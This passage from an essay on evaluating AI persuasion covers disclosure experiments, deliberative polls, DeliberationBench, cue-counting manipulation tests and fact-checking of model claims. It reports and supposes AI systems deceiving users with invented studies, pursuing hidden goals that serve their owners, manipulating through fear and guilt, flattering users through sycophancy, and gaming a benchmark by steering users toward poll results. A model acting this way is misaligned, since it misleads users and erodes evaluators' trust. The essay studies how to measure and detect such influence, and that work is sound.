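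Some participants would also have switched just because the researchers asked twice, and the search group gives a rough estimate of how many. The share of keepers fell by 1.2 points in that group and by 5.2 points in the main persuasion group. The paper's standard errors imply a 95% interval of about 1 to 7 points for the 4-point difference, so disclosing the persuasion probably did make some people switch. The comparison is imperfect because the search page also favoured sponsored books, and the researchers disclosed that too.

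The second choice does poorly on a known-groups test. It did not distinguish concealed from labelled persuasion, since the share of keepers fell by 5.2 points after the first and 5.0 points after the second. It did not clearly distinguish persuasion from neutral chat either, where the share fell by 3.2 points. Salvi and colleagues were surprised that people who had seen the labels reacted as strongly as people who hadn't. They suggest that people learned more from the full debriefing, which presented the experiment as a study of AI manipulation, than from the labels. People may also have inferred from it how the researchers expected them to respond.

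Other features of the study probably made the reaction milder. All the participants had agreed in advance to take part in research that might involve deception. The books came from lists of readers' favourites, so the assistant usually steered people from one well-liked book to another. People might react very differently on discovering that an assistant had steered them into an expensive loan. The second choice also came minutes after the first, before anyone had opened the book. (The researchers later found that they couldn't deliver the books and paid people the retail price instead, but nobody knew this when making either choice.)

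A better re-choice would let people return to the catalogue, with neutral descriptions of every book they had seen. The neutral chat group provides a benchmark, since 26.8% of its members chose a sponsored book. Let p₁ be the share choosing a sponsored book under persuasion, p₂ the share choosing one again after disclosure, and p₀ the share in the neutral group. The part of the steering that disclosure undoes is then:

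(p₁ − p₂) / (p₁ − p₀)

With the real figures for p₁ and p₀ and an invented 45% for p₂, this comes to (61.2 − 45) / (61.2 − 26.8), or about 47%. Disclosure would have undone roughly half of the effect, which researchers could not have learned from the choice between a book and a dollar. The remaining effect might be harmless, because some people may have come to want the promoted book for good reasons.

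### When disclosure makes no difference

With political opinions, disclosure can fail altogether. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) studied autocomplete, which suggests how to continue a sentence as someone types. Across two experiments with 2,582 people, participants wrote about a public issue while an AI system offered suggestions that favoured one side. The issues included standardized testing, the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

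In a survey after the task, participants' attitudes had moved toward the AI system's position. Most were unaware that the suggestions were biased or that the suggestions had influenced them. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before the task and told others between the task and the survey, but neither measure reduced the influence. "Nothing helped," one of the researchers, Mor Naaman of Cornell University, told Scientific American.

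The experiment built on an earlier one in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), in which 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favored one side. The assistant affected both the opinions in their posts, as judged by 500 independent readers, and their answers to a later attitude survey.

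The suggestions had less influence when Williams-Ceci and colleagues showed them to people as ordinary text, so information alone doesn't account for the effect. The researchers conclude that the assistant works partly by leading people to put biased views into their own writing. This fits the choice blindness experiments, in which people moved further toward a false opinion if they had argued for it. But attitudes also shifted among people who used none of the suggested text, so this can't be the whole explanation.

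Disclosure is also harder to use when people were influenced while writing with an AI system. After the conspiracy conversations, the correcting AI system could go through a transcript and rebut each false claim. Someone who has written an essay with biased autocomplete has only her own sentences, not a list of the AI system's claims, so telling her that the assistant was biased doesn't identify anything specific for her to take back.

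In 1994, the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke wrote that to correct for an unwanted influence, people must know about it, want to correct it, know the direction and size of its effect on them, and be able to adjust their response. A general debriefing tells people about the influence and perhaps its direction, but not how much it affected them. People who think it had no effect on them will see nothing to adjust.

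This result concerns people's attitudes after disclosure, not whether they approved of the influence. A participant might keep her new opinion of standardized testing and still object to the biased assistant, or she might think its suggestions had raised fair points. Participants also took the attitude survey in the same session, so it can't show whether the warning would have had more effect after a week's thought. Still, anyone who treats an unchanged answer after disclosure as a sign of reflective endorsement has to explain why these participants' answers should count, given that most of them didn't know they had been influenced.

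### When people stand by a choice

Someone who keeps her book or her opinion after disclosure may be content with the result. She may think the sponsored novel looks good and not mind how she came across it. This is the interpretation that supports treating approval as a sign of legitimate influence, although she may approve of the book and not of the sales pitch. Researchers should therefore ask about the result and the method separately. For the method, they could ask, "Would you want this assistant to advise you again in the same way?" The smoker whom the fake nurse frightened would answer the two questions differently.

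People should also remain content after they learn more. A reader who is happy with her book now can report in a month whether she finished and enjoyed it, and researchers can compare her with readers who chose from neutral descriptions. AI developers have begun to use ratings that people give after seeing how things turned out.

She may instead be attached to the book because she chose it. In a 2014 choice blindness study, Johansson, Hall and colleagues gave people false feedback about which of two faces they had preferred. When participants later chose between the same faces, they became more likely to pick the one they had originally rejected. They had come to like it because they believed they had chosen it. Just owning something can also make people value it more. In 1990, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave coffee mugs to half of a group of students and let them trade.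 The owners wanted roughly twice as much money for a mug as the others would pay.

This kind of attachment would make people stand by a choice whatever led to it, so approval after disclosure would be high whether the influence was honest or manipulative. Researchers can estimate the effect by changing what happens if people do nothing. For a random half of participants, the original choice stands unless they cancel it. For the other half, researchers cancel the choice at disclosure and ask them to choose again from the full list. If 80% of the first group and 55% of the second end up with the same book as before, the 25-point difference reflects inertia or attachment and shouldn't count as endorsement. Researchers can do the same for opinions by showing half the residents their last rating of the traffic charge, with the option to change it, and giving the other half a blank scale.

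Or she may understand the disclosure but not think it applies to her. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a shop survey in which people compared four pairs of stockings and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right much more often than the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it might have influenced them, almost everyone said no. In 1983, the sociologist W. Phillips Davison named a related pattern the "third-person effect", in which people expect the media to influence others more than themselves.

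Researchers can't tell whether a particular person who denies being influenced is right, because they don't know what she would have chosen without persuasion. But they can calculate how many people could be right. In the book experiment, 61.2% of the main persuasion group chose a sponsored book, compared with 26.8% of those who saw neutral descriptions. So at most about 44% (26.8 / 61.2) of the people in the persuasion group who chose a sponsored book could have made the same choice without persuasion. If 80% of them said "I would have picked this one anyway", many would have to be wrong. Salvi and colleagues didn't ask this question, but it would be easy to add.

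Researchers can also make a disclosure harder to dismiss by explaining that a false impression can outlast the evidence for it, because people have already thought of reasons why it might be true. In a 1975 experiment, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked people to tell real suicide notes from invented ones, then gave them scores that had nothing to do with their performance. Even after being told the scores were fake, people who had received high scores rated their own ability at the task higher than people who had received low scores did. In a second experiment, some participants also heard the explanation of why false impressions persist, and this largely removed the effect on how they judged themselves.

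In a similar disclosure for AI persuasion, researchers would first show the resident that she rated the traffic charge at 40 before the conversation and 52 after it. They would also mark the invented hospital study in her transcript and explain that people commonly deny such influence and remember their old opinion as closer to the new one. She would then say in her own words what the AI system had done and whether it had affected her. Ratings drift by chance, so the 12-point change would not prove that the conversation had moved her by 12 points, and the disclosure should include how much the control group's ratings changed.

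If this fuller version lowers approval far more than a general notice does, people who approved after the general notice had probably not applied it to themselves. Researchers would also need to make the comparison after honest conversations, since a detailed account of how someone changed your mind may be unsettling even when every claim was true. Suppose approval after deception is 70% with the general notice and 40% with the fuller version, while approval after honest persuasion falls only from 75% to 70%. The fuller version would then distinguish deception from honest persuasion much better than the general notice does. If approval fell to 40% in both cases, the fuller version would only have made people wary of having been persuaded at all.

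## Deliberative polls as an outside standard

Delayed surveys, counterarguments and disclosure all rely on answers from people the AI system persuaded, and the persuasion may have shaped those answers. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking people who never spoke to the system. If a representative group of citizens changed its mind about the traffic charge after reading balanced material and debating the issue, researchers can check whether the AI system shifts its users' opinions in the same direction.

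### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling in the 1980s. Ordinary polls record what people think about questions that many of them have barely considered. Fishkin wanted to know what the public would think if it had time, good information and a chance to discuss the question. A deliberative poll has five steps:

1. Organisers recruit a random sample of the population and survey everyone before showing them any material.
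2. Participants receive a briefing with the strongest arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee whose members hold different views has checked it for balance and accuracy.
3. Participants meet, usually over a long weekend, in small groups to which organisers have assigned them at random. Moderators make sure that each group covers the arguments on both sides, and keep their own views to themselves.
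4. Each group agrees on questions and puts them to a panel of competing experts in front of all the participants.
5. Participants answer the original questions again in a confidential questionnaire.

Where possible, a control group answers both questionnaires without deliberating. Unlike jurors, participants don't have to agree, and they don't vote by show of hands.

Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, give several reasons for regarding the second set of answers as considered opinions. Few people have much reason to study a trade agreement or a tax reform when their opinion is one among millions of voters', but in a group of a dozen, each opinion matters. Most people also discuss politics with friends who agree with them, whereas random assignment puts them in a room with people who don't. Having to explain their reasons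 to strangers should make them more interested in getting the answer right than in defending their party.

Discussion seems to matter as well as information. Fishkin and colleagues cite experiments in which people who received information without discussion changed their opinions little or not at all. A chatbot can supply the information and many of the arguments, but talking to one is different from talking to someone with a stake in the issue, such as a neighbour whose shop depends on passing drivers.

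*Deliberative Distortions?*, by Luskin, Sood and colleagues, defines "full-consideration" attitudes as the opinions people would hold with unlimited information and unlimited reflection. Supporters of deliberation believe it moves people closer to these opinions, which makes it a practical attempt at the philosophers' idealised endorsement. Nobody can observe full-consideration attitudes directly, so this belief rests mainly on the quality of the procedure.

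### America in One Room

In September 2019, shortly before the US presidential primaries, 526 registered voters met in Dallas for a deliberative poll called America in One Room, and all but three completed it. They discussed 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy, in groups of about 13 that stayed together all weekend. A control group of 844 voters answered essentially the same questionnaire over the same period.

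Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarized, because many Democrats and Republicans had started at opposite ends of the scale. Support changed a great deal on some of them:

| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
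| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |
| Give every newborn a government-funded savings bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |

The control group hardly changed. On 20 of the 26 proposals, the parties moved significantly closer together relative to the control group or ended up on the same side. Republicans softened on immigration, while Democrats became more doubtful about expensive programmes, citing the national debt and differences between regions. Each party's feelings toward the other warmed by 13 or 14 points on a 100-point scale.

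Most of the change in policy opinions didn't last. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports a follow-up survey of both groups in July 2020, ten months after the weekend. The researchers combined the answers on the 26 polarized proposals into scores from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The immigration score had moved 1.17 points to the left over the weekend, and 0.34 points of that shift remained. The economic score had moved 0.53 points to the right, and 0.07 points remained. Once the researchers allowed for changes in the control group, the long-term effects on these scores seemed to disappear.

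These opinions lasted no better than those in the UK policy contest, where 14% of the AI's effect remained after a median of ten months. This is a reason not to use persistence to identify well-considered opinions. Few people think about a policy as carefully as the Dallas participants did, yet the participants' new views faded during a bitter election campaign.

Fishkin and colleagues don't think the fading undermines the method, because they want to know what the public thinks while the arguments are fresh, before people forget them and return to their usual friends and news sources. On this view, people's considered judgment is the one they give at the end of the weekend, and it is better than the one they give ten months later. Delayed surveys rely on the opposite assumption, that people judge better after some time has passed. Researchers who want to use both methods have to explain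 why time would improve opinions in one case and worsen them in the other.

The weekend may have had a more lasting effect on voting. In October 2020, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points among participants but by only 3.8 in the control group. Part of this difference probably existed from the start, since participants had been slightly more liberal and included fewer Republicans. But participants with policy scores near the middle were more likely to support Biden than a model based on the control group predicted. Fishkin and colleagues estimate that the weekend's changes in policy opinion raised support for Biden by about 2 percentage points, which leaves most of the gap unexplained. Participants also followed the campaign more closely and knew more about politics, which they describe as a civic awakening.

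### Comparing AI conversations with four polls

Hewitt and colleagues built DeliberationBench from the results of four American deliberative polls, including America in One Room. The other three, held between 2021 and 2023, dealt with climate and energy, democratic reform and AI chatbots. Altogether, 2,460 people took part. The researchers selected 65 proposals, more than half of them about chatbots.

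They then recruited 4,088 Americans online and gave each of them one topic, such as tax reform or ranked-choice voting. Participants rated the proposals on that topic from 0 to 10, talked with one of six models and rated the proposals again. A random three-quarters of participants discussed their topic with the model, and the rest talked about travel. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Llama 4 Scout.

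Unlike in most persuasion experiments, the researchers did not tell the models to argue for one side. The models' only instruction for policy discussions was not to reveal their name or the company that made them. The researchers encouraged participants to use the model as a discussion partner and explore their own views. These conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of participants said the conversation had changed their views.

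For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change in ratings after the AI conversations with the average change in the original poll. Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to do better after the AI conversations. The association was statistically significant for both the US policy questions (p = 0.02) and the chatbot questions (p = 0.01).

These p-values show that the association is unlikely to be a fluke, but they don't measure its strength. Hewitt and colleagues show the size of the correlations only in a chart. With 29 proposals about US policy and 36 about chatbots, a simple test that treated every proposal as independent would give these p-values for correlations of roughly 0.4. At that size, the poll results would account for less than a fifth of the variation between proposals in how the AI conversations moved people. The underlying association may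 be stronger, because random noise in both sets of averages weakens any correlation between them.

In the group that talked about travel, changes in opinion had no detectable association with the polls (p = 0.46 for US policy and 0.26 for chatbots). Hewitt and colleagues conclude that people's views shifted because they discussed the topic, not just because they thought about it or talked to a chatbot. This is plausible, but the travel group was only a third as large as the other group, so its averages were noisier and a real association would have been harder to detect. A direct test of whether the two groups' associations differed would be more convincing.

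The six models changed people's opinions in similar ways, but participants rated the conversations quite differently. They found DeepSeek's model accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 lower on most of these qualities. The ratings were therefore a poor guide to how the conversations had influenced people.

### Where the AI conversations differed

In the original polls, the average distance between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on the 10-point scale (p = 0.02). After the AI conversations, it was practically unchanged (+0.03, p = 0.71). Hewitt and colleagues hadn't preregistered this comparison.

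They had planned to look at the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings spread around the average. It fell by 0.13 in the original polling data. After the AI conversations, it rose by 0.11 on the US policy questions and 0.10 on the chatbot questions. But the increase wasn't significantly larger than in the travel group (p = 0.07), so it may have had little to do with what people discussed.

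Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, could explain why the parties didn't move closer, though the experiment didn't test this. A supporter of a wealth tax who explores the issue with a chatbot may get a more eloquent version of her own opinion. In Dallas, she might have sat next to someone worried about losing a family business.

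A wider spread of opinion doesn't necessarily mean people deliberated badly. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analysed two large online deliberative polls that covered 32 countries. Deliberation narrowed the spread on some issues and widened it on others. Its effect on who held which opinion was more consistent. Suppose researchers rank residents from the strongest opponent of the traffic charge to its strongest supporter. Deliberation reshuffled rankings like this more than answering the survey twice without deliberating did, on 97% of the questions in one poll and 93% in the other.

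Luskin and colleagues treat a narrowing spread of opinion as a possible distortion, since group discussion might make people conform. The unchanged gap between the parties and the wider spread both suggest that talking to an AI system differs from deliberating with other people, but the unchanged gap is therefore the better evidence.

### Other people's judgment in place of the user's

In the blog post *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, the benchmark's developers, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, propose that an AI system's influence on a user should resemble the influence a deliberative poll on the topic would have had on that user. Nobody knows how the user would have responded, so the researchers use the average change in opinion among people who did take part in a poll. The standard therefore relies on other people's informed opinions instead of the user's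 own later approval.

Using a deliberative poll as the standard solves the problem of the manipulated endorser, because the AI system never spoke to the poll's participants and couldn't have altered their standards. Researchers also don't have to wait a month for an answer. But a user can have good reasons to differ from the average participant. Someone who has to drive to hospital three times a week may rightly become more opposed to the traffic charge as she learns about it, even if most well-informed residents come to support it.

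Hewitt and colleagues describe the benchmark as procedural, since people can agree that a procedure is fair without agreeing on what result it should produce. However, only the poll follows that procedure. The researchers judge the AI conversations by the change in opinion, without checking how it came about. The benchmark includes savings bonds for newborns, a proposal that deliberation turned many people against in America in One Room. A model that turned users against the bonds by inventing a fraud scandal would match the poll as well as one that explained what they cost.

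Matching averages can also hide people whom the system misled in opposite directions. Suppose a deliberative poll slightly raises support for the traffic charge among both its opponents and its supporters. An AI system, meanwhile, tells opponents about the invented asthma study and tells supporters, just as falsely, that a similar charge closed half the shops in another town. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average ratings might be:

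| | Before | After the deliberative poll | After the AI conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents who began opposed | 4 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| Residents who began in favour | 6 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Average | 5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Distance between the two groups | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If the groups are the same size, the average rises by half a point in both cases and the distance between the groups doesn't change. The AI system looks as good as the poll by these measures, even though it deceived every resident and the two groups swapped sides.

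Researchers could expose this deception by comparing people who started with the same opinion. Hewitt and colleagues did this for the chatbot questions and found that the association with the polls held. For US policy, they could separate people only by party, because the other breakdowns of the original polls are unpublished. Even a detailed breakdown could miss lies that depended on something the researchers hadn't measured, such as whether a resident had children. Such lies would often make similar people's opinions diverge, so the wider spread after the AI conversations deserves further study.

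DeliberationBench hasn't yet passed a known-groups test either. All six models behaved normally, so the results don't show whether a deceptive model would score worse. Researchers could add a model instructed to lie and see whether its association with the polls weakened. It might not, because a model whose lies all pushed people toward the poll results would score better than an honest one.

### Objections to the polls

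Experts choose what participants read, and Hewitt and colleagues accept that they can't do so from a completely neutral position. Supporters can reply that people with opposing views check the briefing and that participants can question competing experts. In America in One Room, groups could also send questions to neutral fact-checkers. The same weekend moved opinion to the left on immigration and to the right on the economy, which is some reassurance against partisan bias. But experts on both sides may overlook the same facts, and giving each side equal space can make a weak case look as good as a strong one.

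The questions about chatbots raise a more specific concern because they come from the Meta Community Forum. Arnesen, Tai and Serban's *Deliberation and AI Optimism* describes a poll on generative AI that Stanford ran with Meta, which makes chatbots, and notes earlier evidence that deliberative polling can make people more optimistic about AI. Hewitt and colleagues recommend being especially suspicious when a model departs from a poll in a way that benefits the model's maker. On questions about chatbots, agreeing with the poll could benefit the maker too. That doesn't show that anyone slanted the briefings, but a separate poll with no AI company involved would be a useful check.

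Another worry is group pressure. Cass Sunstein argued that people who discuss an issue tend to become more extreme in the direction they already favoured. *The Empty Chair* (2025) recounts a Colorado experiment by Sunstein and colleagues in which liberals moved further left after discussing three political issues and conservatives moved further right. Fishkin and colleagues reply that deliberative polls remove the main causes of this shift, because the groups are mixed, moderators raise arguments that nobody has mentioned, and participants never have to reveal their final opinion. More than 90% of participants in Dallas strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group.

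Luskin and colleagues, including Fishkin, looked for such distortions in 21 deliberative polls and found no strong or regular tendency for groups to become more alike, more extreme or closer to the opinions of their socially advantaged members. But chance still affects which arguments catch on in a particular group. The 523 people who finished America in One Room talked in only about 40 groups, so their opinions are not 523 independent results. Kroner Dale and colleagues acknowledge that using the benchmark requires assuming that another random sample would have changed its mind in much the same way.

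Hewitt and colleagues also recognize that deliberative polling comes from Western liberal democracy, and that people in communitarian or Confucian traditions may have different ideas about what influence is desirable. But organisers have used the method in about 50 countries. According to Stanford News (2021), residents of Zeguo, a township in China, used it in their annual budget discussions for about 15 years. This shows that the method is useful outside the West, but not that people there would accept it as a standard for judging influence on an individual. The data in DeliberationBench also come only from the United States, so the results can't be generalized to other countries.

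Even a good poll measures considered opinion only on the questions its organisers chose. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) makes this criticism of deliberative polls in general, and adds that they report what a hypothetical, better-informed public would want. If a chatbot convinced a resident that the town needs better buses and that arguing about a charge is a distraction, the resident's rating of the charge wouldn't capture this.

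### Keeping the standard up to date

Poll results also go out of date as the facts and public opinion change. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration for this reason, although it had produced some of the largest shifts in America in One Room. More recent polls could fill some of the gaps. Stanford CDDRL's *Pennsylvania Voters Bridge Deep Political Divides* describes one that covered immigration, but only among voters in that state. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports on another, held in October 2025, which included 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. It dealt with algorithms that make decisions about people, so it doesn't replace the older questions about chatbots.

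Each new AI model also requires a new experiment. To save money and time, Kroner Dale and colleagues plan to simulate the users who talk with each model and run an experiment with real people only when the simulation shows something unusual. They plan to first check the simulation against human data.

That check is important because language models have done badly at a related task. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) used survey records from a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors to create 498 simulated participants with each of several models. The simulated participants reproduced neither the real panel's starting opinions nor the way those opinions changed. Depending on the model, between 29% and 89% of the simulated participants who took a side began in favour of resuming construction. Simulating one person's chat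 with an AI system may be easier than simulating a three-day deliberation, but it also requires a realistic starting opinion and response to arguments.

### Why a perfect match is not the goal

An AI system might also inform people better than the poll did. Suppose the panel's support for the traffic charge fell because members worried about local shops and nobody had good figures. A year later, another town publishes a careful study showing that its shops gained customers. The AI system tells users about the study, and users' support for the charge rises. An evaluation shouldn't mark the system down for this difference from the poll.

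Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large differences of this kind one at a time. Investigators would have to read the conversations and check the new study, and they could overrule the poll based on what they find. The poll is therefore a way to choose which conversations to examine, and can't settle whether the influence was legitimate.

Hewitt and colleagues warn against optimising models for DeliberationBench. In their blog post, Kroner Dale and colleagues add that a correlation of one is not necessarily the best result, though a correlation of zero or below would be concerning. A model trained to raise its score could learn to steer users toward published poll results by whatever means worked. Even without such training, a model might move people in the same direction as the polls with faulty arguments or a one-sided account. The benchmark's developers therefore recommend using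 it alongside tests of whether models lead people to true beliefs and represent different viewpoints fairly.

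## Judging the conversation instead of the person

An AI system's lies may lead a user to the same view as a well-informed panel. Someone has to read what the system said to detect this. The main alternative to asking people later is to judge the conversation by its transcript alone, whatever the user thinks afterwards. Researchers have tried this by counting manipulative techniques in transcripts and by checking facts.

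### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

Google DeepMind's manipulation tests build on the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024). Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits their biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to undermine their ability to decide for themselves.

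Manipulation always causes what El-Sayed and colleagues call process harm, which is damage to a person's autonomy from the way she was influenced. Outcome harm results from her new belief or behaviour, and even rational persuasion can cause it. In one of their examples, an AI system gives someone good reasons to cook a child a nutritious meal, but the child turns out to be allergic to an ingredient. The smoker whom the fake nurse frightened is the opposite case, since the process harmed her but the outcome was good.

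El-Sayed and colleagues recommend focusing on how a model persuades people, partly because people agree more about which methods are harmful than about which outcomes are. Persuading users to count calories helps some reach a healthy weight but endangers those who are already underweight, whereas few people defend manipulation. Developers can also examine a model's techniques before releasing it. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, bans manipulative techniques only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

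The two kinds of persuasion often occur together. A fitness coach may cite solid evidence about exercise and also shame a client about his body. Researchers therefore tend to look for particular techniques instead of classifying whole conversations.

### Counting manipulative cues

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured process and outcome separately. It tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in nine studies on public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India.

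Participants rated their initial view on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then read one-sided flip cards, while others had at least five exchanges with the model, which had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side. In roughly half of these conversations, the researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques. In the rest, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

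The researchers counted a belief as flipped if the participant crossed the midpoint of the scale to the model's side. If the participant already agreed with the model, they counted the belief as strengthened if it moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. They also measured behaviour. In the policy studies, participants could agree to sign a petition and give up part of their bonus for a campaign group the researchers had invented. In the finance studies, they could stake bonus money on their chosen investments.

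To measure process, a language model searched every reply in the policy studies for eight cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning an outside group
- casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user
- casting doubt on the user's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The policy studies produced these results, with the shares for beliefs and behaviour calculated from the published counts:

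| | Told to manipulate | Given only the goal | Flip cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with at least one cue | 30.3% | 8.8% | Not applicable |
| Opponents whose belief flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Agreed to sign the petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |

The model used manipulative cues more than three times as often when Akbulut and colleagues asked it to, but it was not significantly more persuasive. They conclude that the frequency of cues doesn't reliably predict their success.

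The health and finance results complicate this. In health, 55% of opponents switched sides when the model was instructed to manipulate, compared with 41% when it was given only the goal. Across all three domains, the instructions to manipulate significantly increased three of the six measures of belief change and none of the six measures of behaviour. But the researchers counted cues only in the policy studies, so they can't tell whether extra cues caused the larger effects in health and finance.

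People were less likely to change their beliefs when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned a group or cast doubt on people and institutions. These are only correlations. The model may have used guilt when someone was already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective.

The counts are also uncertain. The language model's labels matched experts' labels about 95% of the time on clear examples, but matched human raters' labels only 57% of the time on a set of harder cases. Experts agreed slightly more with the language model than with lay raters, but their agreement with the model was still only 0.15, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. People often disagree about whether a borderline remark is manipulative, so a figure like 8.8% is a rough estimate.

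Cue counts do well on a known-groups test, however. In simulated conversations, 64.5% of the model's replies contained a cue when it had instructions to manipulate, 22.3% when it had only the hidden goal and 1.9% when its task was to help the user decide. Part of this difference is expected, because the researchers had told the model to use the same techniques they then counted. Participants in the real policy studies noticed much less of a difference. They rated the model 3.5 out of 5 for balance when it had instructions to manipulate and 3.7 when it didn't, and found it equally helpful in both cases.

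### Manipulation detectors and belief change

If manipulation detectors measured influence, their scores should rise with the amount people's beliefs change. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,035 people in the US and UK. Each participant chose an everyday question, such as "Should I start investing?", and rated a related statement, in this case that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments. They then discussed the question with GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges and rated the statement again.

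In some conversations, GPT-4o had a hidden aim that served the system's owner, such as selling a product or making the user dependent on it. In others, the hidden aim was meant to benefit the user, and in the rest there was no hidden aim. The researchers also varied whether GPT-4o received a profile of the user.

They then scored every conversation with published methods for detecting manipulation, deception and unethical persuasion. Eight of the nine scores had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04 with the size of the belief change, none statistically significant. The exception was a general rating of how persuasive the conversation was, which had a correlation of 0.14.

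Shen and colleagues argue that safety work should move from detecting tactics toward measuring effects on beliefs. That would be a mistake when judging legitimacy, because honest explanations change beliefs too. The near-zero correlations mean that researchers can't use these detectors to estimate how much people's beliefs changed, but the detectors may still be good at recognizing manipulation. A better test of that would be whether their scores separate conversations with a harmful hidden aim from those without one.

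Language models did somewhat better when Shen and colleagues asked them to predict each person's final rating from the transcript and the initial rating. Predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.38 to 0.46. But even the best model, GPT-4o, missed by 14 points on average. Always guessing "no change" would have missed by about 16 points, the average size of the actual changes. Because the best model did only slightly better than that, researchers still need to ask people what they believe.

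### What fact-checkers can and cannot catch

Fact-checking applies a standard that is narrower than cue counting and easier to agree on. In their 2025 experiments on UK policy, Hackenburg and colleagues had a language model with web search rate 466,769 claims from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample that both rated. The model rated 81% of all claims above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate.

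Judging the conversation catches lies that follow-up surveys would miss, because participants are very bad at noticing false claims. It also works when participants never answer a second survey or have forgotten the conversation.

The share of accurate claims can understate the problem, though. In the settings that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated to be most persuasive, the AI made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate. The averages across all settings were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. The inaccurate share nearly doubled, but the number of inaccurate claims per conversation rose from about 0.9 to about 6.6.

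These figures also don't show which false claims changed people's minds. In the 2026 contest between AI and human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. A wrong date and an invented hospital study each count as one inaccurate claim, although only the study is likely to change anyone's mind about a traffic charge.

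Selective truth is a larger gap, and it misled people in the conspiracy experiments even when the researchers required accuracy. If ten cities introduced a traffic charge and congestion fell in three, an AI system that accurately described those three and omitted the other seven would get a perfect score from a fact-checker. El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking as a persuasive technique, but it isn't one of the eight cues in the DeepMind evaluation, so the system could pass that test too.

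To catch omissions, raters need to know what a fair account would have included. The briefing for a deliberative poll could serve as a checklist, because people with opposing views have already reviewed it. Raters could record how many of the main points on each side the system mentioned. This would bring back the problem of who writes the briefing, and such briefings exist only for topics on which someone has run a deliberative poll.

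Transcript ratings can also miss influence that builds up over many conversations. El-Sayed and colleagues warn that an AI system could persuade someone in steps too small to notice. A rater who sees one step at a time may not notice either. Sharma and colleagues could examine only single transcripts of Claude conversations because of privacy restrictions. They usually couldn't see what the user did next, so they mostly rated each conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions.

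Researchers have begun to follow people for longer. In the *Talk2AI* (2026) dataset, participants had a persuasive conversation with an AI system once a week for four weeks and answered surveys each time. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) assigned 1,400 Americans to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral AI system, or to none. Those with an AI system had twelve conversations over three weeks about questionable personal decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Even a rater who read all twelve transcripts could not have measured the effect in the title, because it concerns how participants felt about talking to other people.

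### Checking transcripts and later judgments against each other

Transcript raters and the people in the conversations make different mistakes, so their disagreements are informative. After disclosure, researchers could sort the cases like this:

| | Person accepts the influence | Person rejects the influence |
|---|---|---|
| Raters found manipulation | She may have misunderstood the disclosure or knowingly forgiven the system, or the raters may have been too strict | Both count against the influence |
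| Raters found none | Both count in its favour | The raters may have missed an omission or earlier conversations, or she may be embarrassed at having changed her mind |

Researchers would learn most from reading the cases where raters and participants disagree. If many participants who reject an apparently clean conversation complain that the system hid the other side, raters need a way to score omissions. If participants accept an invented statistic because they think it was a rounding error, the disclosure needs to state more clearly that the system made it up.

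Transcripts can also correct people's accounts of their conversations. *RealCompanion* (2026) examined ten people's conversations with AI companions and found that the companion started the exchange on 217 of 430 participant-days. Someone who remembers always going to the companion for comfort might judge the relationship differently after seeing that it started the conversation on about half the days.

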